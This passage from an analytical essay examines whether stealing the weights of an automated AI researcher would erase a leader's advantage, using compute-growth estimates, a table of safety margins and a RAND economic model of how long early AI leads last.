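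A tenfold longer time horizon does not make research ten times as fast. Time horizons have grown many times longer since early 2025, but METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. The stolen system would also keep all its original abilities. If it could already automate AI research, it might still be able to improve itself, no matter how far ahead the frontier had moved.

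Some of the growth in time horizons comes from using more compute. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for 46 percent of the growth. If that share still holds, and a thief matched all of the leader's software improvements but its compute did not grow, its time horizon would grow 2.9-fold in a year instead of tenfold.

### Would theft erase the leader's advantage?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that a thief could catch up. His greatest fear was that China might steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. He wrote that China could then automate its own research, even if it had been far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish."

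In the two-holder example, this is true of software on the day of the theft, but a leader with ten times the compute soon gets ahead again. Once the leader has used the system for three months, the thief needs another six and a half months to match that progress. Aschenbrenner's essay suggests, however, that China might build far larger data centres than the United States, partly because it could build power plants and other infrastructure more easily. The essay also suggests that China might be less cautious.

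Ryan Greenblatt and Epoch AI also expected more compute to be a major advantage. The two-holder example is consistent with their view but can't confirm it, because the example assumes that more compute means more research.

Theft could be dangerous even if the leader stayed ahead, because the leader might need a longer lead to test its systems or negotiate with its rival. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would mean a reckless race.

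Suppose the leader needs a year of full-speed work to go from the automated researcher to a far more powerful system, and that without theft, its rival would develop the same automated researcher a year after the leader. The table shows how long the leader could delay and still finish first.

| Rival's compute compared with the leader's | Value of a | Margin without theft | Margin after theft |
|---|---|---|---|
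| One-tenth | 0.5 | 38 months | 26 months |
| One-tenth | 0.25 | 21 months | 9 months |
| One-half | 0.5 | 17 months | 5 months |
| One-half | 0.25 | 14 months | 2 months |

Theft shortens the leader's margin by 12 months in every row. That is about a third of the margin if the leader has far more compute than its rival and extra research effort is fairly productive, but most of the margin if the two have similar compute.

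The leader would not know which row it was in. No one has a good estimate of *a* for fully automated research, and a rival government might hide how many chips it had. A cautious leader might plan for the smallest margin and hurry, even if it had two years to spare. Its rival would be uncertain too, and might hurry because it hoped the leader's advantage was small. The theft could therefore make both sides take more risks without changing who finished first.

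### When do early leads last?

A race between two AI developers is only part of the competition between countries. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models how a lead in AI might turn into a lasting lead in income. The model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following group of countries in AI quality, how widely AI is used, and computing hardware.

In simplified form, the equation for the technology gap after the initial head start is

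dX/dt = λX + βZ

X is the gap in technology and Z is the gap in how widely each side uses AI, both in logarithms. If λ is negative, knowledge spreads to the follower and the technology gap tends to close. With λ at −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. If λ is positive, better AI helps the leader develop still better AI. The coefficient β measures how much the leader learns from using its systems.

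Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values for these and other inputs. The follower eventually caught up in about 20 percent of them, and that share hardly changed when the leader's initial head start rose from three months to 24. But with fast-moving investment, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 62 percent of simulations with a 24-month head start, compared with 46 percent with a three-month head start.

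In 96 percent of the cases with a hundredfold gap, AI reinforced its own progress. This figure depends heavily on the assumptions, because Sytsma drew λ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the simulations from the start. The report presents its results as patterns in the model, not as forecasts.

The equations have no separate term for theft, but one can be added. A single theft would bring X close to zero and leave the leader's hardware and wider use of AI untouched. If λ were positive, any remaining advantage would open the gap again. Frequent theft would act more like a negative λ, because technology would keep flowing to the follower. As in the simpler race, one theft mainly delays the widening of the gap, while repeated theft can change the long-run result.

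Leads can last even when technology spreads. In one of Sytsma's examples, technology and its use both spread quickly, but the leader learns so much from using AI that the gap still grows. A thief that had to hide its stolen system would miss some of this learning. A government could avoid the problem by using the system openly at home, though this might reveal the theft.

The leader can also spend its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI and earn still more. A thief saves the cost of developing the system, so it could spend more on chips if it were able to buy or make them. The timing of a theft might matter as much as its success, because a thief that copied the system before the leader had built much more hardware would have less to make up. Sytsma simulated followers that tried to slow the leader down, for example by restricting its access to chips, after it had become five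 times as rich as they were. Even the strongest measures prevented a hundredfold gap in only about 12 percent of the cases with self-reinforcing AI, compared with 93 percent of the cases without it. Measures taken earlier worked better.
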